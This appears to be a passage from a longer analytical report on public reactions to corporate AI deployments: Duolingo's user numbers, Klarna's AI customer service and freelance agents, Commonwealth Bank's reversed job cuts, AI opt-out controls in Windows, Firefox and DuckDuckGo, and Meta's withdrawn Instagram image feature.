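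The opposing argument is that Duolingo lost young users in the United States and that growth elsewhere hid the loss. The protest was strong on TikTok, which has a young audience, and concern about AI has risen fastest among Americans under 30. When an analyst asked in November 2025 how close the company was to getting its US marketing back on track, von Ahn said he expected the return of the provocative posts to help there. He added that a partnership had brought in quite a lot of users in Asia.

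Such a loss could easily go unnoticed in a worldwide total. For example, if Duolingo had ten million daily users in the US and lost 5% of them, it would lose 500,000 people, but only about 1% of its daily users worldwide.

Duolingo's chess course makes the total even harder to interpret. It had just over a million daily users in mid-2025 and ten million by autumn 2026. Duolingo's total daily users rose by 17.2 million over roughly the same period, so chess players could account for up to half of the increase. Many of them may also study a language. Even so, the growth doesn't show that learners who left over AI came back.

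Later figures make lasting damage in the US seem less likely. Von Ahn said in August 2026 that US growth had increased "quite a bit", and in the next quarter growth sped up in eight of Duolingo's ten largest countries. But new American users could have replaced the ones who left. The protest probably did small and temporary harm, perhaps mostly in the US, and the pause in posts probably caused much of it.

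Duolingo could settle most of this with its own records, especially daily use by country and age in the weeks around 28 April 2025. If the memo drove people away, existing users with long streaks should have stopped within days, and more often in countries where the memo got a lot of attention. If the pause in posts was the cause, those users should have kept using the app while new sign-ups fell, mainly in places where the posts had been popular. Renewal rates up to spring 2026 would show how many of the subscribers who threatened to cancel did so.

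## Klarna's AI customer service

Klarna, a Swedish bank that lets shoppers buy now and pay later, began using an AI assistant for most of its customer service chats in early 2024. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that quality had suffered and promised that customers could always reach a person. The assistant still took about two-thirds of enquiries, although many news stories called the announcement a reversal. Six months later, Klarna reported that the assistant was doing more work than ever. The promise helps customers who want to talk to a person but does much less for the people who used to answer their questions.

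### How the service works

Customers who open a chat reach Klarna's AI assistant first. It handles simple questions well, such as whether a payment has gone through. According to Klarna's *Annual Report 2025*, the assistant runs day and night in more than 25 markets and over 35 languages. If it can't solve a problem, the customer can ask for a human agent or request a callback through the website.

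In *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, a 2024 podcast from Klarna investor Sequoia Capital, Siemiatkowski explained how the company built its AI customer service. It grew out of a tool for settling disputes, such as when a customer says a parcel never came and the shop says it sent one. The tool used OpenAI's technology to gather relevant information and help staff decide, and within months they had cleared a backlog that had always existed. Klarna then let the AI answer customers directly. Siemiatkowski compares it to an employee who arrives each day having forgotten everything about Klarna, so the company had to write manuals that a stranger could follow.

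Klarna required that customers always know whether they were talking to AI, but a bug broke this rule in a few thousand early chats. Staff who read the transcripts thought the AI had done a good job, which made them less nervous about launching it.

The biggest gain from Klarna's AI assistant was speed. A chat took about 14 minutes with a human agent and two with the assistant, mostly because agents handled several customers at once, which kept each one waiting.

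About 30% of customers didn't use the assistant, most often because they typed "Agent" as soon as the chat opened. Siemiatkowski thought many of them had just had bad experiences with older chatbots and didn't particularly want a person. The assistant also transferred some customers to human agents itself. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested it in 2024 and found that it recited Klarna's help documents accurately and quickly sent him to human support. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) quotes him calling it basically a filter.

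Human agents handle the cases that the AI does not resolve, by phone and email as well as chat. Klarna's *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant* (2026), a job advertisement from June, describes a job that involves handling "complex, high-friction cases" from start to finish, contacting customers before a problem gets worse, and using AI tools to suggest how Klarna could stop it from recurring.

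### What Klarna has reported

In February 2024, Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two-thirds of the total, and was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Fortune (2024) reported that the company expected a gain of $40 million.

The assistant reduced the need for agents by much less than two-thirds. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, Siemiatkowski said that Klarna had needed 3,000 agents on average and now needed a little more than 2,000. The 700 workers in the headline are 23% of 3,000. The assistant probably took the quickest chats, and people still had to answer the phone.

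Klarna's customer service costs also fell, from $0.32 per transaction in early 2023 to $0.19 two years later, according to CX Dive. Klarna was processing about 2.5 million transactions a day in 2025, so saving 13 cents on each would come to nearly $120 million a year. That is two to three times the savings the company has credited to the assistant, which suggests that much of the fall had other causes. One possible cause is the outsourcing of customer service jobs in 2023, before the assistant existed.

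By November 2025 the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Klarna had gained customers in the meantime, so the assistant may have done more work without handling a larger share of the total.

### The promise of a human

In a Bloomberg interview published on 8 May 2025, Siemiatkowski said that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was lower quality. He thought it critical to make clear to customers "that there will be always a human if you want".

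It isn't clear which part of the service had got worse. Ivanova takes him to mean that chatbots are cheaper than people but not as good at some jobs. But he went on to talk about investing in the quality of *human* support, so he may also have meant the agents Klarna hired cheaply through contractors. Later that month, Klarna told investors that customer satisfaction had held steady since the assistant's launch. All of this could be true, because average satisfaction can stay the same while the few customers with difficult problems get worse help.

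Klarna already offered the option of a human before 2025. Siemiatkowski told CBS News in early 2024 that people should still have that option, and he told Sequoia Capital that human agents weren't going away any time soon. The emphasis on human service was new in 2025, as was a pilot scheme in which freelance agents would work from home and choose their own hours, an "Uber type of setup". PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Siemiatkowski hoped these agents would eventually replace the few thousand that Klarna outsourced.

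At the time of the interview, the scheme had two agents. Klarna was still not replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that "we're very much still AI-first". Another spokesperson said in CX Dive that the assistant was handling two-thirds of all enquiries, the same share as at its launch. Siemiatkowski denied that he was reversing course on AI, and his denial was more accurate than the headline of the article that reports it, *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* (Mousicos, 2025).

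### What happened next

Later in 2025 Klarna moved some of its staff into customer service. According to CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, they came from teams including marketing, engineering and legal, and managers had first told them their roles were "no longer a priority". Nobody outside the company knows how many employees were moved. The moves could mean that Klarna had too few people to answer customers, or that it had employees it no longer needed elsewhere.

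Klarna's total workforce, including consultants, kept shrinking, from 3,841 at the end of 2024 to 3,149 a year later. The annual report still describes outsourcing customer service as a strategic choice, so the freelancers had not replaced the contractors by early 2026. If Klarna counts the freelancers as consultants, it had at most 354 freelancers at the end of 2025, and probably far fewer, since consultants do other work too.

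The scheme seems to have grown since then. In 2025 Klarna wanted native Swedish speakers, but by June 2026 it was advertising for speakers of any of 12 languages, from Finnish to Portuguese. That suggests the freelancers now serve customers in much of Europe.

In *From returns to restaurant bookings* (2026), Klarna also announced an AI personal assistant that people can message on WhatsApp and iMessage. It will shop, make bookings and manage returns. EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group* (2026) reports that only a small group had access when it opened on 17 November.

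Klarna did recruit human agents, but on a different kind of contract, and there is no sign that they were the people whose work the assistant had taken over. The story of a company that fired people, regretted it and hired them back still circulates, however. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026), published in November, names Klarna as an example.

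### Which worry does the promise answer?

The 2024 announcement made some people angry about job losses. CX Dive reports that Siemiatkowski later recalled them saying, "You're laying people off because of AI". It isn't clear whether the promise of a human, made 15 months later, was a response to them. Siemiatkowski justified it by the quality of the service and the benefit to the brand, and didn't mention layoffs.

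Those reasons are believable. A customer whose refund is missing may well leave if nobody at the bank will talk to her, and admitting to lower quality is embarrassing for a chief executive. But Klarna was also about to go public, which it did that September, so it had a motive to sound attentive. Klarna had advertised the freelance role in March 2025, so the pilot can't have been a reaction to the headlines that May.

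The promise mainly addresses a worry about daily life, being stuck with a machine. It also leaves most of the empathetic work to people, which participants preferred in the experiments by Bhoumik and colleagues.

### The old jobs and the new ones

Klarna says that the assistant put nobody out of work. It argues that the agents worked for contractors, which could move them to other clients. In 2024 Siemiatkowski added "as far as I know", which was sensible because the agents were other companies' employees. He later said without qualification that nobody had lost their job.

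Many of Klarna's customer service workers had been its own employees until shortly before its AI assistant launched. In 2023 the company transferred some of them to Foundever, a large American outsourcing firm. A spokesperson told Sifted that the old roles of those who refused would no longer exist. Klarna then planned to move about 500 more jobs in 10 markets to Foundever and the consultancy Accenture, with the same salaries and teams, according to Payments Dive. When the assistant launched a few months later, Klarna could truthfully say that it employed no customer service agents and was laying none off.

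The freelance jobs Klarna began offering in 2025 are quite different. The details below come from Klarna's 2025 advertisement, *Customer Trust and Experience Consultant*, and from the 2026 version.

| | Outsourced agents | Freelance agents |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | A contractor such as Foundever | None, as they are self-employed |
| Pay | Same salary as before, for those who moved from Klarna in the later transfer | From 400 kronor an hour (about $41 in May 2025), before VAT |
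| Hours | Klarna checks working hours when it audits contractors | Agents choose when to work, but Klarna generally expects about 100 hours a month |
| If Klarna needs fewer agents | The contractor may find them another client | They have to find other work themselves |
| Equipment | An employer would normally provide it | Their own computer, headset and internet connection |
| Location | Many countries | Sweden |

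The freelancers may well earn more per hour than the outsourced agents did. If 700 agents cost Klarna $40 million a year, each cost about $57,000, or roughly $32 an hour for 1,800 hours of work, and the contractor would have kept part of that. A freelancer gets $41 an hour, but has to cover social contributions, holidays and sick days out of it. Wages also differ a lot between countries, so $32 may have been good pay for some of the outsourced agents.

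A freelancer who works 100 hours a month at the basic rate earns 40,000 kronor before tax and those other costs. Klarna doesn't cap hours, so some agents can treat it as a full-time job. In 2025 the advertisement mentioned bonuses that could raise pay to as much as 1,000 kronor an hour, but by June 2026 a bonus scheme was only "in the works".

The freelance jobs look less secure than the outsourced ones. A contractor's employees usually have a notice period and some protection against dismissal, while freelancers have only what their contracts provide. Outsourced jobs aren't necessarily good either. Klarna's annual report lists excessive overtime and inadequate wages as risks among its suppliers. The company audits its customer service contractors every year, according to the report, but has set no measurable targets for improving conditions.

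It also matters who can get the new jobs. The 2025 advertisement welcomed "experienced customer service professionals" alongside students and people from finance or operations. The 2026 version asks for a background in technology, operations, finance or business, or at least a year of university, and requires applicants to live in Sweden. A Foundever agent in Portugal who lost her Klarna shifts in 2024 would have had to move to Sweden to apply. Siemiatkowski also suggested that some agents could be enthusiastic Klarna customers.

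For people worried about income, Klarna's promise means fairly well-paid but insecure jobs for a different group of workers. It could still preserve some work, because Klarna has to pay enough people to keep the promise.

### A bank that kept the jobs

Commonwealth Bank of Australia did reverse a decision to cut jobs. In July 2025 it said it would cut 45 call-centre roles after introducing a voice bot to talk to callers. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that managers were offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August the bank apologised, accepted that the roles were not redundant and let the staff keep them.

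This case directly addresses the worry about displacement, but only for 45 people. The union had a formal way to challenge the decision, and the bank had justified it by a fall in work that its own staff could see hadn't happened. Neither a customer revolt nor a general change in attitudes to AI caused the outcome. If the voice bot had reduced the number of calls, the union's argument would have been much weaker.

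Klarna's outsourced agents had less bargaining power because they worked for other firms and were spread over many countries. Klarna could use fewer of them without laying off any of its own employees.

### Do customers accept AI service?

In a December 2023 survey of 5,728 customers by Gartner, a research firm, 64% said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service. Their most common concern was that it would become harder to reach a person, ahead of lost jobs and wrong answers. If that is still the most common concern, Klarna's promise addresses it.

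Other surveys have similar results, but they come from companies that sell customer service software. In a 2024 Verint survey cited by CX Dive, more than two-thirds of customers had had a bad experience with a chatbot, usually because it couldn't answer their question. In a Five9 survey from March 2025, 86% thought that empathy and human connection mattered more than a quick response. How much empathy matters depends on what the customer needs, though, and it matters little to someone who only wants to know whether a bill is paid.

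These answers are stated preferences, and they describe chatbots that are at least a year and a half old. The wish to deal with a person might outlast complaints about chatbots' wrong answers, which can go out of date as the technology improves.

Klarna's figures on what customers do are more favourable to AI. About two-thirds of enquiries stay with the assistant, even though people can ask for a human agent. But the assistant is the default, so that share includes people who would have picked a human if the chat had opened with an equal choice between the two. Siemiatkowski predicted in 2024 that the share would rise as customers learned that the assistant was good. It had not risen by May 2025, possibly because the remaining questions were too hard for the assistant or because a third of customers were not persuaded.

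Companies may also be having doubts about replacing customer service staff with AI. CX Today cites a Gartner prediction that by 2027 half of the businesses planning to cut customer service staff because of AI will drop those plans. The prediction is about managers' decisions, and managers could change their minds because customers complain or because the software works poorly.

### Legal rights to reach a person

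Some governments have begun to give customers a legal right to ask for a person. A Spanish law of December 2025 lets customers of large companies ask to speak to a person and bars those companies from relying on automated answers alone. It gave the companies a year to adapt. An EU directive on financial services sold at a distance, which has applied since June 2026, lets people dealing with a chatbot or similar tool ask for human help before they sign a contract and, in justified cases, afterwards. Consumer credit has its own EU rules, so this right may not cover everything Klarna sells.

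Rules like these make it harder to tell why a company offers customers a human agent, since a company that promises one in 2027 may just be complying with the law. Klarna made its promise before either rule took effect, so it wasn't simply obeying them, though the EU had adopted its directive in 2023 and a bank would have known the requirement was coming.

The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would go further. Callers could ask to speak to a person in the country, and companies that moved call-centre work abroad could lose access to federal grants and loans. The bill tries to protect jobs as well as service, but a company could still replace most of an American call centre with AI if it kept enough people for the callers who asked for one.

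## Windows, Firefox and DuckDuckGo: removing AI features or letting users switch them off

Klarna customers can avoid the AI assistant by typing "Agent", but people who don't want AI in their operating system, browser or search engine need a setting that turns it off, which may not exist. In 2026 Microsoft removed some AI buttons from Windows but added an AI agent that most home users can't switch off. Mozilla gave its Firefox browser one switch for generative AI features, and about 1% of users turned them all off. The search engine DuckDuckGo offers a version without AI and held a public vote in which about nine in ten voters rejected AI. People who complained about Windows and Firefox mostly wrote about control, clutter, privacy and quality, and hardly ever about jobs.

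### Recall and the "agentic" Windows

In May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for the new Copilot+ PCs. Recall saves a picture of the screen every few seconds so that users can search for anything they have seen, such as a recipe or a message. Security researchers found that the test version kept the text from these pictures in a database that other software on the computer could read, so malware could have copied months of someone's messages and bank details at once.

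In June Microsoft responded to worries about privacy and security by making Recall opt-in, encrypting the data and requiring users to identify themselves by face, fingerprint or PIN before opening it. Days later Microsoft postponed the launch. Recall reached testers in November 2024 and other owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025.

Meanwhile Microsoft kept adding AI to the rest of Windows, much of it under the name of its assistant, Copilot. Microsoft's *Introducing a new generation of Windows experiences* (2025) announced an "Ask Copilot" action for text and images. Windows Latest's *Microsoft responds to Microslop criticism by scaling back Copilot in Windows 11* (2026) reports that even Notepad, a plain text editor, gained a text-writing tool and prompts to pay for Copilot and Microsoft 365. "Microslop" combines "Microsoft" with "slop", a word for low-quality AI output.

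On 10 November 2025 Pavan Davuluri, the head of Windows, wrote on X that Windows was "evolving into an agentic OS", meaning one in which AI agents carry out tasks for the user. Most of the replies were hostile, and many people said they would move to Linux or a Mac. Davuluri closed the replies. He later told the technology writer Gergely Orosz that Microsoft had a lot of work to do on everyday usability, mentioning inconsistent dialogue boxes and the needs of expert users, but he did not offer to drop the agents.

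### The promise of March 2026

Davuluri gave a fuller answer on 20 March in Microsoft's *Our commitment to Windows quality* (2026), a letter to the volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Only one of the seven immediate changes it listed was about AI. Microsoft would be "reducing unnecessary Copilot entry points", starting with Notepad, Photos, Widgets (small panels of news and weather) and Snipping Tool, which takes screenshots. The other six changes were to the taskbar, updates, the file manager, widgets, the testing programme and its feedback app.

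An entry point is a button or menu item that opens Copilot, so Microsoft could keep this promise without removing any AI from Windows. The letter also makes a broader commitment to lead with "transparency, choice and control" when bringing AI into Windows. This commitment is harder to check but matters more to someone who wants no AI at all. *Trust But Verify*, a sceptical commentary on the technology site Thurrott.com, describes the letter as "a curious combination of specific and vague".

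ITPro's *Microsoft is rolling back 'unnecessary' Copilot features on Windows* describes the letter as the company's second retreat on AI features in a month. Windows Central had earlier reported that Microsoft had put off some AI features planned for Windows 11.

### Did Microsoft keep the promise?

Six weeks later, Microsoft's *Windows quality update* (2026) reported the first results. Microsoft had removed the "Ask Copilot" buttons from Snipping Tool and Photos, and had replaced Notepad's Copilot icon with a "Writing Tools" label. In July, Davuluri published a progress report, Microsoft's *Windows quality* (2026), which said that many of the year's improvements would start reaching ordinary PCs in the autumn.

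The annual Windows 11 update, version 26H2, began rolling out on 29 September (Giret, 2026, *Microsoft Starts Rolling Out Windows 11 Version 26H2*). The most prominent of its new AI features is an agent that replaces the old search in the Settings app. Users describe a change in ordinary language, and the agent finds the setting and changes it. Microsoft created a policy to disable the agent but restricted it to the Enterprise, IoT Enterprise and Education editions, according to *Microsoft prometió un Windows 11 con menos IA* (Miranda, 2026), a Spanish-language article that draws on a report by Neowin. Most consumer PCs come with Home or Pro, and their owners can't disable the agent even by editing the registry, where Windows keeps its settings.

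| Item | What Microsoft did | Can home users avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Ask Copilot" in Snipping Tool and Photos | Removed the button | Yes, it is gone |
| Copilot icon in Notepad | Renamed it "Writing Tools" | They can ignore it |
| Widgets | Made them quieter by default; neither progress report mentions removing Copilot from them | They can turn widgets off |
| Recall | Made it opt-in before release | Yes, by leaving it off |
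| Agent in Settings | Added it in 26H2, on PCs that can run it | No |
| Connectors that let AI agents use files and settings | Added them | Partly, since agents need permission to use files, but home users can't turn the connectors off |
| Copilot itself | Kept it and gave it a larger role | They can choose not to open it |

Microsoft kept the narrow promise in two of the four apps, and arguably in Notepad too, if a new label counts as a reduction. Miranda judges the company in the headline against a promise of "less AI", which goes further than anything in Davuluri's letter. But the Settings agent conflicts with the commitment to choice and control, because Microsoft built an off switch and withheld it from most consumers. Some of the policies are still tied to test versions of Windows, so Microsoft could yet extend them to more editions.

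It is unclear how much public anger contributed to the March changes. They followed months of criticism, and Davuluri presented them as a response to feedback. But removing scattered Copilot buttons would also make sense if Microsoft wanted people to use one central assistant. By September it was unifying Copilot and treating it as the core of its long-term AI strategy, according to *The AI built for work* (Rubino, 2026). Microsoft would also have lost little by removing the buttons if few people clicked them, but only Microsoft knows how many did.

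### How Firefox got its switch

Mozilla's AI plans drew objections even though it described them as optional from the start. *Introducing AI, the Firefox way* announced in November 2025 an "AI Window" for chatting with an assistant while browsing. The window would be "completely opt-in", and the ordinary and private windows would stay the same.

Anthony Enzor-DeMeo became Mozilla's chief executive in December. In his first post on Mozilla's blog, he wrote that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser". He also wrote that people should always be able to turn AI off easily, but the phrase "AI browser" got most of the attention. Hidde, a blogger who used to work at Mozilla, sighed when he read it. He was already using a version of Firefox without AI, though he found the features themselves fairly sensible. His reaction resembles the experiment in which the words "artificial intelligence"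 made people less keen to buy an otherwise identical television.

In February 2026 Mozilla announced a set of AI controls, which it released with Firefox 148 on the 24th. The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* quotes Enzor-DeMeo as saying that the switch was already planned but he "expedited it, given the community feedback". In a later essay, *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) wrote that another reason was that he too was annoyed at seeing AI pop up everywhere.

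Companies rarely give such direct evidence that a backlash affected a product. He says the backlash brought the switch forward, but that Mozilla would have built one anyway. Mozilla also has a commercial reason to offer it, since Firefox has just over 2% of the browser market and an easy way to turn off AI sets it apart from larger rivals.

### What the switch covers and leaves on

A user opens Settings, selects "AI Controls" and turns on "Block AI enhancements". On a desktop computer, Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* lists five features that this blocks:

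- translation of web pages
- suggested descriptions of images that a user adds to a PDF, which help people who can't see them
- suggested names and tabs for groups of tabs
- key points from a page, shown before the user opens the link
- a sidebar for a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude

The switch also blocks features that Mozilla adds later and the pop-ups that promote them, and it stays on after updates. Turning it on deletes any AI models that Firefox has already downloaded to the computer. A user who wants only translation can turn on the switch and then make an exception for it. Firefox for iPhones has a similar switch, which covers page summaries and translations, according to Mozilla's *Control AI features in Firefox for iOS*.

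Mozilla seems to have extended the controls to new features as it promised. The AI Window has since become Smart Window, which can use a person's open tabs and browsing history with their permission. *Mozilla Firefox*, a German guide for system administrators, lists Smart Window among the features they can block. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* shows that in September 2026 it was still an optional beta feature, available in English in the US and Canada. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) reports that Mozilla widened the test later that month.

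Three kinds of AI remain when the switch is on. Firefox keeps its traditional machine learning, such as systems that rank or classify things. Extensions lose access to Firefox's own AI but can still contact outside AI services. The switch also doesn't affect websites or search engines, so someone who blocks AI in Firefox can still see an AI summary above Google's search results.

### Is Firefox's AI on or off by default?

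Published accounts disagree on whether Firefox blocks AI features by default. Privacy Guides' *Firefox 148 Releases with Promised AI Killswitch Feature* (2026) says that it does, and Dataconomy also describes the features as disabled until the user activates them. But Mozilla's instructions explain how to turn the block on, which implies that it is off by default.

The confusion comes from the three settings that each feature can have:

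| Setting | Does the user see the feature? | Can it run? |
|---|---|---|
| Available | Yes | Yes, if the user chooses to use it |
| Enabled | Yes | Yes, the user has opted in |
| Blocked | No | No |

The block is off by default. According to a user in a Mozilla forum, features normally start as "Available", and Firefox doesn't download the AI models until someone agrees to use them. People who don't want to be offered the features therefore have to opt out.

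Much of the argument in that forum is about this difference. It began when stef, a Firefox product manager, posted *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, inviting comments on a test version. One critic wanted a "permission switch" that would start in the off position. A defender of Mozilla replied that the AI was already off and asked whether people were "just cross that it asks". Some evidently were, because they didn't want a browser to offer AI at all, and several suggested moving it into an extension that people could choose to install.

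### How many people used it

In the months after the launch, about 1% of Firefox users turned AI off completely and another 3% turned off particular features. If those percentages apply to all of Firefox's around 200 million monthly users, about two million people turned AI off completely and another six million turned off particular features. People were more likely to turn off features that seemed close to generative AI, and most found translation useful.

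The Next Web concludes that people wanted the option but didn't want to use it. That is true of some people, but the 1% probably understates how many would rather not have AI in their browser. Some have never heard of the controls, and some see no need to block a feature that does nothing until they click on it. Others may have left Firefox, as several people in the forum said they had, so the figure wouldn't count them. It may also exclude people who have stopped Firefox from reporting usage data, who could well be the ones who most dislike AI.

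The other 96% haven't necessarily accepted AI, and Enzor-DeMeo warns against reading the figure as a sign that people love it. Outsiders could tell whether users like the features only if Mozilla published how many people use each one more than once.

### DuckDuckGo's vote

In January 2026 DuckDuckGo asked the public to vote "Yes AI" or "No AI". About 90% of the roughly 175,000 votes were for no AI. The company offers versions of its search engine with and without AI. The AI-free version leaves out both AI-written answers and links to DuckDuckGo's chatbot. It also filters AI-generated pictures out of image results using lists of sites known to host them, but it misses some because nobody has a complete list.

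DuckDuckGo's main search engine can still show AI answers unless the user turns them off. The company's policy is to make AI optional, and PPC Land's *Firefox hands you the AI kill switch you've been asking for* notes that DuckDuckGo's browser also lets people disable AI in the settings. The vote was good publicity for that policy, and anyone on the web could take part, including people who had never used DuckDuckGo.

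The result can't show what all users want, because people chose whether to take part and those who dislike AI had more reason to. For example, a search engine might have 25 million users, of whom 30% would rather have no AI and 70% are content with it. If 2.1% of the first group and 0.1% of the second voted, there would be 157,500 votes against AI and 17,500 for it. That means 90% of the 175,000 votes would be against AI, although most users have no objection to it.

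More generally, the odds in a vote equal the odds among all users multiplied by how much likelier opponents are to vote. A 90% result means odds of nine to one, and many different publics could produce it:

| Share of users who oppose AI | How much likelier opponents must be to vote |
|---|---|
| 10% | 81 times |
| 30% | 21 times |
| 50% | 9 times |
| 90% | Equally likely |

Collecting more votes doesn't solve this, because a million votes with the same imbalance would still come out at 90%. Pew's surveys of about 5,000 adults are much better evidence of public opinion, because Pew recruits people at random rather than waiting for volunteers. The yes-or-no question also forced people to pick a side even if they liked AI translation but disliked AI answers, or only wanted an off switch.

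Usage figures elsewhere look very different from the vote, but they have the opposite bias. Only about 4% of Firefox users blocked any AI, and most US adults say they read the AI summaries in search results. A vote mostly counts people who care enough to act, while counting settings changes means assuming that everyone who does nothing is satisfied. It would help to know what share of DuckDuckGo's regular users choose the AI-free version and stay with it, though that would still miss people who don't know that version exists.

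The same caution applies to complaints. During the Firefox dispute, technology writer Dash (2025) observed that people on Hacker News and Mozilla's forums treat it as "received wisdom" that everyone resists AI in their tools. People on those sites know far more about software than most Firefox users do.

### How defaults decide the outcome

Suppose that 5% of a browser's 200 million users ever change a particular setting. An AI feature controlled by that setting would reach 10 million people if it were opt-in and 190 million if it were opt-out.

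| Share who change the setting | Reach if opt-in | Reach if opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 99% |
| 5% | 5% | 95% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The default affects how many people use a feature unless half of all users change the setting, which is rare. In practice, the share who turn a feature on will differ from the share who turn it off, but both are usually small.

Users' opinions can be the same whether a feature starts on or off. Suppose 30% want the feature, 30% don't want it and 40% have no view. If one in six of the people with a view opens the settings, 5% of all users turn the feature on when it starts off, and 5% turn it off when it starts on. A manager might therefore call the feature a success because 95% left it on, or cancel it because only 5% turned it on.

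People may leave a setting alone because they don't know it exists, because they expect the company to have chosen sensibly, or because hiding one button isn't worth the time. Companies know this and often choose defaults with care. For example, Microsoft's *What's new in Windows 11, version 26H2 for IT pros* (2026) says that a built-in tool for recording signs of an attack is off by default. Microsoft could have left the Settings agent off by default too.

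The Settings agent has no off switch, so it reaches every Home and Pro user whose PC can run it, and Microsoft gives up the chance to learn how many of them would have declined it. Firefox's default has a weaker effect, because users who ignore the settings menu still have to agree before most of the AI features do anything.

A company could avoid much of the problem by asking everyone once, with no answer selected in advance. One forum user proposed that Firefox show its AI controls to new users during setup. The answers would be better evidence of what people want than a vote or a usage figure, though the wording and button size could still influence them. Fewer people would also use the feature, which is probably one reason so few companies ask.

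### What people complained about

**Clutter and poor quality** dominated the criticism of Windows. Campus Technology's *Microsoft Reduces Copilot Integrations in Windows 11* (2026) describes months of complaints about buggy updates, unwanted AI and a feeling that Copilot had taken priority over the operating system. Users also complained about speed. In his letter, Davuluri promised faster apps and lower memory use, but he did not blame AI for the slowness. AI seems to have been one of several annoyances for many users, and it may have angered them more because Microsoft was working on it while other faults remained.

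The Firefox critics wrote more about control and trust. Several objected to having to opt out. Others doubted that switching the AI features off would really disable them, or expected an update to turn them back on. Defenders pointed out that Firefox is open source, so outsiders can check what it does, and that translation happens on the user's own computer. Local translation is better for privacy than sending the page to an outside service, which some critics suggested instead. One person also described how a malicious website might attack the browser through its AI.

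Some forum users objected to harms to society, including environmental damage, AI companies' use of pirated writing, and chatbots that had encouraged people to kill themselves. But in the first 40 or so replies to stef, nobody mentioned losing a job or being paid less. The closest complaint was the one about pirated writing, which concerns authors' rights and perhaps their income. Jobs don't come up in the accounts of the Windows dispute either.

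This is reasonable evidence that jobs were not the main complaint, though nobody seems to have counted the complaints systematically. People who write to a browser maker naturally write about the browser, so a translator who has lost clients to AI might say only that she doesn't want it in her sidebar. The features themselves also affect what people complain about. A button in Snipping Tool doesn't obviously replace anyone, whereas Duolingo said outright in its memo that contractors would lose work.

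Settings that turn off AI features work well for people who dislike clutter or want more control over AI, which is a common wish. They do less for people who don't trust the company, and nothing for people who object to its involvement in AI. A retired computer engineer told Mozilla that he had used Firefox since the beginning and was leaving because it had adopted AI. He said he didn't care that he could switch it off.

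## Meta and Google withdraw image features within days

In July 2026 Meta and Google each withdrew an AI image feature within days of launching it. Meta's feature, which let people make pictures from strangers' Instagram accounts, lasted three days. Critics worried about consent and, for performers, about income. Google's feature lasted one day and let people alter satellite views in Google Earth, which critics worried would make people stop trusting satellite images. Both companies kept their underlying image generators, and there were no reports by early December that either feature had returned.

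### Meta's use of public Instagram accounts

On 7 July Meta added an image generator called Muse Image to its chatbot, Meta AI. A user could name a public Instagram account in a request, and the AI would make new pictures from that account's photos. Meta included every adult's public account unless the owner opted out, and it didn't tell people when someone used their likeness, according to Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026). Metricool's *Meta Launches Muse Image* reports that private accounts and those of under-18s were exempt, but that pictures made before someone opted out stayed up.

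Objections came quickly. The consumer group Public Citizen called the feature an "egregious invasion" of privacy. In Australia, the member of parliament Allegra Spender said she was really worried and opted out at once, according to AdNews' *Meta muzzles Muse* (2026). On 9 July SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, urged all Instagram users to opt out and posted instructions. It called anything short of a clear opt-in "unacceptable", according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Creative Artists Agency, which represents actors and other performers, complained to Meta on its clients' behalf and asked it to "make protection the default", according to Tubefilter (2026).

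Meta at first defended the feature by citing protections against violent, sexual or defamatory pictures of real people. These protections didn't address the main complaint, since an inoffensive picture can still use someone's face without permission. On 10 July, about 77 hours after the launch, Meta added a note to its announcement saying that the feature had "missed the mark" and was no longer available.

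The note in Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) covers only the use of public Instagram accounts. Muse Image stayed in Meta AI, and Meta kept more than 30 effects for Instagram Stories, image generation in WhatsApp in some countries, and its plans to bring the generator to Facebook, Messenger and advertisers. People can still give Meta AI an existing photo to edit, so someone could probably save a stranger's picture and upload it, though this is less convenient than the feature Meta removed.

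### Privacy for most people, income for performers

For most Instagram users, the feature raised a personal worry about daily life. A teacher with a public account, for example, might not want a former pupil to put her in an invented scene, even a harmless one. She would lose control over how her face is used but no income, since she doesn't earn money from it.

An actor would lose that control too, but she also earns money from the use of her face. A company that wants her in an advertisement normally has to agree a fee with her, and she can refuse if she dislikes the product or has promised to work only for a competitor. If anyone can make a convincing picture of her with the product for free, she may lose the fee, and she could lose an existing contract if a fake image shows her endorsing a rival. In its statement, CAA mentioned preventing "unauthorized endorsements" and letting artists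 set their own terms. The agency also had its own income to protect, since agents usually earn a commission on their clients' pay.

Performers also had a harder choice about how to protect themselves than the teacher, who could make her account private with little downside, because many actors need a public account to promote their work.

There is less evidence of worry about income than about privacy. SAG-AFTRA's statements were about consent and the dangers of digital copies, and neither the union nor CAA gave an example of a performer who had lost money, though three days was hardly long enough for one to emerge. Both worries led to the same demand, that Meta ask permission first, and withdrawing the feature addressed both. That is unusual among these cases. Klarna's promise that customers could always reach a human, for example, helped customers much more than workers.

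### Fake satellite pictures in Google Earth

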